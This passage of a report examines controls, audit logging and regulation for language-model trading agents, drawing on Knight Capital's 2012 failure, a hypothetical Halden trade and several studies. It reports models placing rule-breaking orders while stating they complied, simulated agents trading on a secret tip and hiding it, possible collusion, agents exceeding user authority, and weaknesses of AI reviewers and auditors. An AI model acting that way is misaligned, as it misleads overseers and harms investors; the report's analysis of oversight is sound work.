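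A circuit breaker pauses trading for everyone, including firms whose own controls have failed. But it responds only to price, so the Halden team could lose most of its money on bad trades without moving any price enough to cause a pause. It may also fail to trigger during a larger fall if the price drops too gradually, as happened in Wang and Saxena's simulated headline crashes.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

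On 1 August 2012, a software error tested several of these controls in live trading at Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once it had traded all the shares a customer wanted. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code, which reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed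 to install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

On 1 August, 212 customer orders reached that server and activated Power Peg. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders after the customers had received all their shares. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of about $3.15 billion, on which it lost more than $460 million. In 37 of those stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

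| Check | What Knight had | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | A cap of 9.5% from the best quoted price | It did not cover the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened |
| Duplicate check | No comparison of orders entering and leaving the router | The router kept filling completed orders |
| Position limit | $2 million on the account that collected the unmatched trades | The limit had no connection to order entry, so trading continued |
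| Firm-wide capital limit | None that could block orders | Positions grew to billions of dollars |
| Alerts | A monitoring screen without automatic alerts or displayed limits | Staff saw the positions growing but could not quickly find their source |
| Procedure for stopping | No guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system | Staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading |

A cap on order size would probably not have helped Knight, because its average trade was only about 100 shares. Comparing the orders entering and leaving the router would have exposed this particular fault, but a capital limit connected to order entry would have worked whatever the cause. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a limit of $2 million would have stopped the router within about a second. Even a limit of $100 million would have stopped it in about 40 seconds, and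 the loss would have been about $7 million if it had shrunk in proportion.

Knight also had a warning before the market opened at 9:30 that morning. Starting at 8:01, the same faulty installation caused its systems to send staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned Power Peg. Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Staff made matters worse when they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. A firm whose agents place strange orders might likewise start editing prompts while the agents are still trading. It needs a rule for when staff should disconnect the agents before looking for the cause. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, the first under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013).

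### Why an instruction in a prompt is not a limit

Limits written into the agents' instructions cannot block an order, though they are easier to set up. A prompt only influences what a model generates, and something else, such as an instruction to maximize profit, may have more influence on the output.

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models break rules they have just read. In the simulation, a model starts with $100,000 and trades one stock for ten days, making three decisions a day. The prompt states the rules of one of five markets, such as a ban on short selling or on trading after the price has moved more than 10% in a day. The model writes its reasons, a statement about compliance and an order. Ordinary code then accepts or rejects the order without using the reasons or the statement. The researchers made the price jump about 15% on one day and drop about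 15% on another so that the rules on price moves would apply.

The code rejected 8.9% of GPT-6 Astra's orders, 11.5% of Claude Fable's and 18.9% of Kimi K3's. Astra's figure is low partly because it placed no orders in 42.5% of its sessions, and each of these counts as a session without rejections. If sessions without orders are left out, Astra's rate is about 15% and Claude Fable's is 13%.

Some of the rejected orders broke rules that the model could not fully check, because the prompt omitted details such as how many shares it had bought that day. In a smaller comparison where the prompt included the missing details, the rates were still 7.8% for Astra and 12.3% for Claude Fable.

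In an earlier round of tests, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro held 900 shares in a market with the 10% rule. It wrote that the price had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding the 10% daily band". It then ordered the sale of all 900 shares and wrote that the order complied with every rule, but the code blocked the sale.

If a firm placed 200 orders a day, 23 would fail the checks at Claude Fable's rate. The real number would probably be lower, since prices rarely jump by 15% and some of the simulated traders had instructions to take risks or avoid detection. But the firm would still need something other than the prompt to catch orders that broke its rules.

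Luo and colleagues also tested whether a second model could review the orders. They gave four models 128 orders that the code had rejected and 128 that it had accepted. Given the rules, the account and the order, Claude Fable approved 8 of the 128 rejected orders. When it was also given the trader's rationale, it approved 19. Adding an instruction to check the order independently reduced this to 2. Neither change had a clear effect on the other three models, which approved between 13% and 17% of the rejected orders even with the instruction.

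The reviewing models made mistakes about cash, holdings and borrowing limits, which ordinary software can check with simple arithmetic. None of these mistakes involved the rules on price moves or same-day resale. A risk-manager agent can also be compromised, so its approval should never be the only control.

Language models also did worse than simpler software at spotting manipulative trading, which RTS 6 requires firms to monitor. Luo and colleagues scored detectors with F1, which falls when a detector misses cases or raises false alarms. The best language model scored 70.9%, compared with 89.2% for a standard statistical classifier. The classifier had learned from 900 labelled examples, while the language models had none, so the test does not show which would do better with equal preparation. But it suggests that a firm with labelled examples should try the simpler tool first.

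### Limits in published trading agents

Since the prompt is not enough, it matters whether the designs that developers copy include other controls. In Wang and Saxena's study, two experts rated 15 published designs against a checklist. None of the papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for a language model. Six designs received partial credit for loss limits, and none received full credit. The ratings cover only what the papers describe, so private versions may have controls that the papers leave out. The finer distinctions between grades are also uncertain, since a language model that applied the same checklist disagreed with the experts on 53% of the ratings.

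Wang and Saxena inspected the seven designs with released code and found no stop-loss, position limit or drawdown limit outside the model in any of them. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is a field that the model fills in when it writes its report. The $37 stop-loss on the Halden position would therefore be only a number in a document until software placed it with a broker. The QuantAgent paper describes a stop-loss and a separate risk agent, but its released code contains neither.

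Wang and Saxena also timed five complete runs of TradingAgents with its smallest model and shortest reasoning. The median run took more than 240 seconds, which is too slow for an emergency stop. A system trading at Knight's pace would make more than 350,000 trades in four minutes.

None of the releases can send orders to a market, so anyone who deploys one has to write that connection and can add the checks there with little extra code. Letteri's AgenticAITA, which is not among the 15 designs, already has a few fixed checks between its agents.

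In the United States, the broker's own checks also apply. But the Market Access Rule is meant to limit the broker's financial exposure, and a customer who pays in full creates little of it. An agent could therefore spend a customer's entire balance on Halden without breaking such a limit. Limits on the customer's own positions and losses have to come from the agent's software or optional account settings.

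### Permitted orders and unhedged positions

Limits apply to one account or one firm at a time. If 400 accounts each sell 1,200 Halden shares on the same morning, each order is for about $48,000 and can pass every check described above. Together the accounts sell 480,000 shares, worth about $19 million, and push the price down much as the agents did in Wang and Saxena's simulation. If the accounts are with different brokers, no broker sees the full amount. The exchange does, but its circuit breaker acts only after the price has moved.

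Stopping has risks too, because the firm still owns whatever it has bought. Suppose the Halden team buys $48,000 of Halden shares and plans to sell short $48,000 of a rival pump maker's, so that a fall in the whole industry would cost it little. If a loss limit or kill switch takes effect between the two trades, the team holds the Halden shares without the hedge. A 10% fall in both shares would cost it $4,800, which the short sale would have offset. A kill switch that cancels every open order may also cancel the stop-loss on shares the team holds.

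RTS 6 requires firms to arrange another way to manage outstanding orders and positions after a shutdown. The Halden team could plan to cancel only the agents' new orders, leave the stop-loss in place, and have a person ready to make the short sale by hand. But that person could not make the sale while an exchange had paused trading in the rival's shares.

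## Records that let an outsider check a decision

Hard limits would have allowed both orders the Halden team based on the false contract story, for 1,200 shares on Wednesday and 600 more on Friday. Suppose the water utility denies the contract the following week, the price drops, and an internal auditor has to explain Friday's order. The trader agent's explanation may not reflect why it placed the order, so the auditor needs other evidence.

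For these cases, Ren and colleagues propose testing whether a reviewer can reconstruct one decision from the records alone, including the inputs, the stored material the agent retrieved, its tool calls, its output and any human intervention.

### The record of Friday's order

The table adapts an example by Ren and colleagues to the Halden team and adds the messages between agents. All the entries are invented.

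| Field | Friday's entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and sources | The contract story, with its publisher, full text and arrival time on Monday; share prices up to Friday | News and price feeds, logged by ordinary software |
| Stored belief | "Halden outlook positive", written on Monday, read on Wednesday and Friday | Software logs the times, but an agent wrote the text |
| Messages | The analysts' reports, the debate and the risk team's comments, each with sender and time | Software logs the delivery, but agents wrote the text |
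| Model and settings | Each agent's model version, prompt, tools and sampling settings | Ordinary software |
| Rationale | "Positive outlook supports a larger position", with 80% confidence | The trader agent's word alone |
| Authorization | Buy 600 shares; $100,000 position limit passed; approved by a named employee | Software outside the model, and the employee |
| Broker confirmation | 500 of the 600 shares bought | The broker |

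In their example, Ren and colleagues treat only the rationale as depending on the agent's word, which is reasonable if the agents cannot edit the log. However, the stored belief and the messages are also model-generated text. The log proves that the sentence "Halden outlook positive" was in the trader's prompt on Friday, but not that the outlook was positive or that the sentence caused the purchase.

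The record becomes much more useful if software links the belief to the story it came from and each order to the beliefs in its prompt. The auditor can then trace Friday's order back to the story and the story forward to Wednesday's order, without suspecting an unrelated bond purchase on Thursday. None of the designs that Ren and colleagues reviewed tracks which beliefs later decisions relied on.

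The last row reveals a separate fault. If the team's memory shows 1,800 shares and the broker's statement shows 1,700, the agents wrongly assumed that the whole order had gone through. An outsider can find this error by comparing the two numbers, without judging anyone's reasoning.

### How much of this researchers record

Ren and colleagues rank evidence roughly as a financial auditor would. The agent's own reasoning and stated confidence rank lowest, then the firm's internal logs, then reruns and stress tests, then inspection of the model's internal workings. Confirmation from outsiders, such as a broker or an exchange, ranks highest. A log that the agent can rewrite drops to the lowest level, however detailed it is. The ranking measures how far a reviewer can rely on the evidence, not how much it explains. The broker's confirmation is the strongest item in Friday's record, but it doesn't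 explain why the team wanted the shares.

The survey also checked which of ten kinds of record each published study used as evidence. Reasoning text and time-stamped inputs were the most common. Only a handful of studies linked orders to the intent behind them, recorded human intervention, used outside records or reran decisions on identical inputs. No study recorded more than three of the five elements that Ren and colleagues consider necessary to reconstruct a decision: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, a link from order to intent, the model version and settings, and human intervention.

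One person assigned these codes, often from summaries of the studies, and Ren and colleagues call them provisional. The survey also covers research papers, so it cannot show which records brokers and funds keep. The five elements may not be enough for a team with a memory, because they would leave out the belief that connected Monday's story to Friday's order unless the firm counted stored beliefs as inputs.

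The debate system that Huang and colleagues built is not in the survey, but it seems to come closer to recording all five elements than any study that is. The system gives every figure in the agents' memo an identifier. Agents must cite these identifiers in numbered claims, and under the most detailed instructions each position must cite the claims that support it. The system keeps every proposal, critique and revision in a log that it can only add to, and it saves the settings of each run. It appears to cover four of the five elements, lacking only human approval because no person took part. But the agents choose the citations, so an auditor could follow the stated argument from an interest rate to a shareholding without learning whether the rate influenced the shareholding.

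### Running the decision again

An outsider can test whether an input influenced a past decision by rerunning the decision with and without that input. This works best if the team makes the same decision whenever it gets the same inputs, but agents often don't.

The most widely cited figures come from an early version of a study by Raffi Khatchadourian of IBM. Ren and colleagues report that the study covered more than 4,700 runs on three finance tasks, and that models with 7 to 20 billion parameters repeated their decisions almost perfectly but were right 20% to 42% of the time. By their account, frontier models were 50% to 96% repeatable, and no model was both repeatable and accurate.

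The current version of *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) supports less than that. It drops the portfolio task because that task's totals and labels were inconsistent, and relies on 2,957 runs of the other two. In one, an agent decides what to do about a suspicious transaction. In the other, it handles an error in financial data, such as a negative price. The accuracy scores are no longer among the findings. The table gives the share of data-error cases in which every run agreed.

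| Model | Runs per case | Same decision | Same tools in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 84% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 94% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 84% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 64% | 20% |

Across both tasks, the models that ran on their providers' servers gave the same decision on every run in 64% to 94% of cases. The small models were run more times per case, which made full agreement harder to reach. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all match in 73% of cases, but eight runs will all match in only 43%.

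Newer models repeat their decisions more reliably, though the measure is more lenient. Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 similar cases. On average, 95% of Terra's runs on a case and 94% of Sonnet's gave the most common decision for that case. Only 52% and 45% followed the most common path, meaning the same tools with the same inputs and results. In one case, Sonnet decided to escalate all three times, but one run searched the history of earlier fixes with slightly different terms and found nothing, while the other two found a relevant entry. An auditor who compared only the decisions would have missed that one of them rested on less evidence.

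A model can also repeat the same wrong decision. In another test, a small model called Granite chose "investigate" in all three runs for a $20 discrepancy, although the rules required it to escalate any discrepancy of $10 or more.

All these cases are synthetic and none involves choosing a trade. A trading team should be harder to replay than a single agent, because a difference in one agent's output changes what the next agent reads. If each of the 11 language-model calls behind a TradingAgents decision independently repeated its output 95% of the time, all 11 would repeat their outputs together 57% of the time. The auditor can avoid some of this difficulty by replaying one agent at a time with the recorded messages from the others.

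A fair replay must also recreate the original conditions. If the news analyst searches again after the utility's denial, it will find the denial, so the replay has to supply Monday's search results. The agent may then search for something it didn't look up on Monday, so the auditor needs a rule for what results to give it. The model may have changed too. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, found that providers' new releases changed the financial actions that models took in past cases. Recording the version name lets the auditor attribute a difference to an update, but it does little to help rerun a model the provider has withdrawn.

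Even under perfect conditions, a single replay is weak evidence. If the team would buy Halden 70% of the time on the same inputs, about three in ten reruns will end without a purchase just by chance.

### Gaps that look like complete records

The logs in Khatchadourian's first study were flawed. When the software could not find a valid decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default, such as "investigate", and the log did not distinguish these defaults from real decisions. The software also rewrote the logs of cases where decisions had varied, leaving the tool results empty in the cases where a reviewer would most have wanted them.

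To see whether agreement between runs would expose such gaps, Khatchadourian deleted tool calls from the records of 48 runs. The records still agreed perfectly, because each was missing the same thing. They also all passed a file-format check. A check for required tools caught the deletions in 24 runs but missed those where the tools had been optional. Only comparing the records with a second record, written as each tool finished, caught all 48.

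A firm could likewise check the Halden team's log against the logs of the news service and the broker. That would be a stronger check than Khatchadourian's second record, which came from the same program as the first, so a fault in the program could have affected both.

### Which agent made the mistake

With a complete record, the auditor can try to identify which agent was at fault. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test for this, Who&When, built from failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. A method must name the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. The paper's best method found the agent in 53.5% of runs and the step in 14.2%.

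Results have improved a great deal since. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to map which steps used information from earlier ones, mark suspicious steps, trace what followed from them, and judge which correction would have made the run succeed. Across all 184 Who&When failures, this method identified the agent at fault in 72.3% of runs and the step in 52.7%. With the same underlying model, the three methods from the 2025 study identified the step in 18% to 32% of runs, so much of the gain comes from the tracing.

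On a newer collection, Who&When Pro, Deng and colleagues reached 85.4% accuracy in identifying the agent at fault and 80.3% in identifying the step. Those runs are probably easier to diagnose, because each has a known cause, which real failures may not. According to *ReCast* (2026), the collection was made by planting one controlled error in each of a set of successful runs and keeping only the runs that then failed. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites work arguing that a single decisive step is often poorly defined. It also warns that the position of the labelled step can distort the scores, since a method may do well by guessing where errors usually occur.

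Accuracy also depends on the kind of failure. The method in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) found the decisive step in 55% of failures from automatically generated teams, but only 29% of those from a hand-built system. A small model trained for the task in *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) found the step in 63% of runs like those in its training data and 20% of runs in Who&When. A trading firm should therefore try such a tool on its own past failures before relying on it.

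The layout of the record also matters. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, without changing the text, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on the step rose from 21% to 48%. The stronger Claude Opus 5 gained only about two points, presumably because it could already work out the structure.

Much of the difficulty lies in telling an agent that introduces an error from one that passes it on. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a program correctly named Braintree and Honolulu as the birthplaces of American presidents that are farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error reached the final answer. *BLADE* therefore checks at each handover whether the receiving agent used its source correctly. On four sets of failures, adding these checks raised the accuracy of identifying the step that introduced the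 error by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

In Halden's case, the news analyst accurately reported a false article. The memory kept the conclusion but dropped the source, and the trader relied on that conclusion twice. If blame goes to the earliest correctable error, the analyst is at fault for not verifying the story, but the firm might prevent more losses by making the memory keep its sources. The auditor also has to decide whether there was an error at all, because a well-reasoned trade can lose money, unlike the benchmark tasks, which have right answers.

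### A language model as auditor

People cannot read every record if agents trade all day. Ren and colleagues propose an audit agent to do the first reading. Ordinary software would keep the records, replay decisions and compare the team's holdings with the broker's. The audit agent could read this material but not change it. It would pick out cases, reconstruct timelines and draft findings, citing the entries behind each one. A person in internal audit would check those entries and sign.

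The auditor may overlook the same faults as the traders. Ren and colleagues want it to run on a different model family, but models from different companies share many errors. Suppose a team's decisions contain 100 faults, and the auditor normally catches 70% of faults. If nearly every current model overlooks 40 of them, the auditor will catch only about 70% of the other 60, or 42. The comparison with the broker does not have this weakness, so the firm should use software for every check that software can do.

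An auditor that reads the rationale may also be swayed by it. In one of Khatchadourian's banking tests, a model had to decide whether an agent could use an expired referral offer. It approved 18 of 20 requests that included the agent's reasoning and 1 of 20 that did not. This was a single selected case, removing the reasoning also shortened the text, and a second model rejected all 40 requests. But Claude Fable was also more lenient towards rule-breaking orders when Luo and colleagues showed it the trader's rationale. An audit agent could write its first finding from the other records before reading the rationale.

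Ren and colleagues describe another shortcut in Luo and colleagues' simulation. Language models looking for misconduct relied partly on agent names that revealed each agent's role. Without the names, the models' F1 scores dropped by 8 to 18 points.

A firm also can't validate an audit agent by checking that it is consistent. Khatchadourian gave two models 108 banking situations with known rules, three times each. The more consistent model gave its most common verdict 99% of the time but matched the rules in only 55% of its answers. The other gave its most common verdict 93% of the time and matched the rules in 83% of its answers.

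The human signature adds little if the person sees only the audit agent's findings, because they won't see the faults the agent missed. The person should also examine some randomly chosen trades that the agent passed. Ren and colleagues suggest planting known faults in a backtest and counting how many of the affected decisions the audit agent finds but ordinary software misses. The design is sensible, but there will be no results to support it until someone runs such a test.

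### What firms have to keep

In the United States, SEC Rule 17a-4 governs how broker-dealers preserve their records. Under amendments in force since January 2023, a firm that keeps records electronically can either use storage that nobody can overwrite or keep an audit trail from which it can recreate any record that someone has changed or deleted.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Article 19 sets a minimum of six months for keeping those logs. Financial institutions keep them with the documents that financial law already requires. But the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include algorithmic trading, so Ren and colleagues conclude that these duties may not apply to a trading agent.

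Neither rule settles whether prompts, memory and debate transcripts count as records, though the order and the broker's confirmation clearly belong in the firm's books. A second debate on the same inputs may go differently, so a firm that deletes the transcript may be unable to recover what the agents wrote. This weakens any argument by the firm that such material is working data, like the intermediate values in a pricing formula, because anyone with the formula and its inputs can recalculate those values.

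Ren and colleagues recommend applying the same retention and access policies to agents' logs as to the firm's books. A belief stored in January may still influence an order in September. If the firm deletes January's log after six months, the auditor will find the belief in the team's memory but not the story it came from. The firm should therefore keep the source of a belief for as long as agents can use the belief, and count the retention period from the last order the belief influenced.

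## What regulators require and what they are considering

If Friday's purchase of Halden shares leads to a complaint, a regulator may read the same records as the internal auditor to decide whether anyone broke a rule. The EU and the United States adopted their binding rules on automated trading before language models could trade. Since then, regulators have addressed agents mostly through guidance, which explains how supervisors interpret the rules, or through speeches and consultations, which create no duties.

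### Who answers for an agent's trade

An agent cannot hold a licence or pay a fine, so responsibility for its trades falls on a person or a firm. Under RTS 6, the binding EU regulation on algorithmic trading, an investment firm remains fully responsible when it buys or outsources its trading software. The Halden team's owner therefore could not avoid its duties by blaming the company that trained the model. ESMA's 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services likewise holds a firm's management responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them.

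In the UK, responsibility can also fall on a named individual. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can penalize a senior manager if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, discussed what this could mean for trading systems that their users don't fully understand. Jonathan Hall sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system. He warned that heads of trading would have to answer for such systems if anything went wrong, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*

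RTS 6 applies only to algorithmic trading, so a firm first has to know whether its agents' trading meets that definition. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) gives the definition from MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms. The definition covers trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order. Almost any role for the algorithm counts, except routing orders or processing completed trades. A team of agents that decides how many Halden shares to buy clearly meets the definition.

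Requiring a person to approve the order on a screen probably doesn't change this, because the software still chooses the quantity and sends the order. But RTS 6 doesn't cover programs that only make investment decisions, if a person then places the orders by hand. A firm might therefore avoid the regulation by having an employee retype each of the team's proposals into a separate system, even if the employee never questions one.

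FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers, requires anyone primarily responsible for designing or significantly changing an algorithmic share-trading strategy to register as a securities trader. In an agent team, rewriting the fund manager's prompt may change the team's trades as much as rewriting a formula. A broker that treats prompts as ordinary text could let unregistered staff make such changes.

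Most of these duties apply to firms, not to retail customers who connect an agent to a brokerage account. The broker must still check the orders, but the customer has no duty to test the agent. If the agent spends $48,000 on Halden because of a false story, the customer will usually bear the loss unless the broker or the software's developer breached a duty.

The Financial Policy Committee regards liability and compensation in such cases as unresolved, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). A firm that receives an order will also need to establish which system sent it, whom that system represented and what it was permitted to do. The FCA plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The plan will not be binding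 until the FCA turns it into rules.

### Algorithms from an outside supplier

Few trading firms train their own language models, so most agent teams depend on a supplier. ESMA (2026) published its February briefing to help national supervisors apply existing rules more consistently, including those on outsourced trading systems. AI is one of several subjects it covers. According to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, the briefing addresses who must comply when a firm uses a third party's algorithm or an order passes through a chain of companies.

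The guidance on changes is harder to apply to language models. ESMA expects a firm to retest an algorithm after any material change, including any modification that may alter its behavior or risk. According to CMS, the firm must also approve each material change and record when it happened. These steps are simple when the firm's own programmers edit a formula. But if a supplier updates its model overnight, the Halden team may trade differently the next morning although nobody at the firm changed anything. The firm can't approve an update it doesn't know about, so it needs a contract that requires the supplier to keep the model version fixed or give notice of changes.

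A requirement to retest after each modification is hard to apply to a team with a memory. The stored sentence "Halden outlook positive" changed the team's behavior on Wednesday and Friday, so read literally, the requirement called for a new test when the sentence was stored. Retesting after every stored sentence would make the memory unusable. It is more practical to treat stored beliefs as inputs and test beforehand how the team behaves when some of them are false.

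ESMA's capacity test matters much less for such teams. A firm must show that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months, but the test doesn't check whether the orders are sensible. If the Halden team's busiest hour had 15 orders, its systems would have to handle 30 in an hour.

### Agents that exceed their authority

FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), which offers guidance to American brokers, defines an agent as a system that can autonomously perform and complete tasks for a user. The risks it lists include an agent going beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority" (FINRA repeats the list in its announcement).

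The words "actual" and "intended" describe different failures. Suppose a customer gives an agent access to an account holding $40,000 and tells it to put $5,000 into water companies. If the agent spends $8,000, it has exceeded the instruction, and a spending limit would have stopped it. If it sells the customer's bond fund to raise the $5,000, it may have stayed within its permissions and the wording of the instruction but done something the customer never wanted. Software can enforce the first kind of boundary only if someone has written it down, and the second kind is mostly unstated.

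According to FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, ordinary supervision may fail with agents because they may be less transparent and predictable than supervisory practices assume, and because they lack employees' tacit knowledge. For example, a junior trader would probably phone the customer before selling the bond fund, even if no manual required it.

FINRA suggests that firms restrict what agents can do, track their actions and decide where a person should be involved. For generative AI in general, Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) highlights more specific suggestions, such as logging prompts and outputs and recording which model version the firm used. These suggestions create no new legal requirements, but FINRA's binding supervision rule applies whatever technology a broker uses. A broker that had read the guidance and still let its agents trade without restrictions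 would find it hard to argue that its supervision was reasonable.

### Model-risk guidance that leaves agents out

Banks also manage model risk, the chance of losing money because a model is wrong or misused. A bank usually keeps a list of its models, monitors their performance, and has each one checked by people who did not build it. Before an agent team could trade, an independent validator might test how it responds to false headlines or corrupted account records.

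The main American guidance on model risk was SR 11-7, from 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, because the regulators consider such models novel and rapidly evolving. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* concludes that banks must work out for themselves how to handle agents.

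The gap is smaller in practice than it sounds. SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, and the Federal Reserve says a bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for ignoring it. A brokerage owned by a bank must still obey the Market Access Rule, and hedge funds were never subject to the guidance. But banks lose an agreed standard for checking a model before it trades, which staff could have cited when a trading desk wanted to start quickly.

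The agencies plan to ask the public for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI, according to *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) from the OCC, which regulates national banks. Such a request may lead to guidance later. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consultancy Charles River Associates, still described the request as planned.

The UK and Canada, by contrast, include AI models in their model-risk guidance. The Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, sets principles for banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Canada's Guideline E-23 takes effect in May 2027 for federally regulated banks and insurers. Neither is a statute, but supervisors can press a bank that falls short of their expectations. An international bank could therefore have to validate the same trading agents in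 London and Toronto but find no equivalent guidance in New York.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties apply mainly to uses it classes as high-risk. In finance, these are assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, not trading.

The European Commission probably could not add trading to the list on its own, because it can add only uses that fall within areas the Act already names and that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. The nearest area is access to essential services, which hardly covers a fund buying shares.

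The Act also imposes duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, including providing documentation to businesses that build on them. Suppliers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", which in the Act means large-scale harm to public health, safety, rights or society. A supplier could meet these duties without testing whether many copies of its model would all sell the same share in response to a headline.

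### Misconduct that nobody intended

Suppose the Halden team places large buy orders, cancels them before they are filled, and sells shares it already holds while other investors are still reacting to the apparent demand. If a person planned this, it would be spoofing, a form of market manipulation. But nobody told the agents to do it, and they may have learned the pattern from past trades that made money.

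American law often depends on a person's state of mind. The main statute against manipulating share prices requires a purpose of inducing others to trade, and the general fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, requires an intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness. A prosecutor who cannot find anyone at the firm with the required state of mind has a weak fraud case. The SEC could still accuse a broker of failing to supervise its system, as it can when an employee misbehaves, and that charge depends on what the managers did or neglected to do.

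Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, an order can count as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a misleading signal about supply, demand or price. The regulation explicitly mentions algorithmic trading. A regulator could therefore penalize a firm for its agents' orders without proving that anyone meant to deceive. Criminal punishment under EU law generally still requires intent.

Teams of agents in simulations by Onyame and colleagues regularly traded on a secret tip and then hid it. American insider trading law treats a trade as based on inside information if the trader was aware of the information at the time. A company can defend itself by showing that the individual who made the investment decision did not know the information and that the company had reasonable policies to prevent its misuse. If the tip was in the trader agent's prompt but no employee had seen it, it isn't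 clear which individual made the decision or whether the company can use that defense.

Collusion is harder for regulators to act against because competition law usually requires an agreement, or at least some contact that replaces independent decisions. Firms may lawfully watch their rivals' prices and adapt to them. An investigator looking at the trading programs that Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied would find unusually high profits but no agreement.

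Messages between agents at different firms would make a stronger case for collusion. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a shared booking system had sent travel agencies a message about capping discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined the scheme unless they distanced themselves from it. If only a firm's language-model agents received such a message, a court would have to decide whether the firm knew of it.

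If liability requires intent, firms may have a reason not to look closely at what their agents are doing. A firm liable for every harmful effect could be penalised despite taking reasonable care. A duty to test for manipulation and stop it once discovered reduces both problems. RTS 6 already requires firms to monitor for manipulation, though one firm's monitoring cannot reveal collusion that is visible only in the combined trades of several firms.

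### The Bank of England's growing concern

None of the duties described so far covers firms that each obey the rules but all sell at once. The Bank of England has written about this more than most regulators. Its April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* set out the Financial Policy Committee's view that a firm's own controls and ordinary supervision can reduce the risks from its AI, including agents, but that weaknesses in widely used models could affect many firms together. It also raised the possibility of a model learning that market stress is profitable and acting to make it more likely.

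The Bank of England's Hall told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that he saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, according to Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. When the same committee accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened, the Bank disagreed and pointed to its scenario analysis and simulations, which would focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

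The simulations are part of Project Logos, which the Bank runs with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. Language-model agents act as portfolio managers in an artificial market, and the researchers study which parts of an agent's design make it trade like the others. The Bank uses "herding" to include correlated trading.

The Bank's deputy governor for financial stability described the project in June 2026 in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a collapse. She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to approve everything agents do. Industry participants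 had told the Bank something similar in February, according to *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026).

Seers (2026) wrote for Reuters that the speech signalled a need for AI-specific rules, after years in which the Bank had called its existing frameworks sufficient. Breeden was more tentative in the speech, saying that regulators must keep asking whether technology-neutral rules are enough, and that better governance and accountability frameworks "may be needed".

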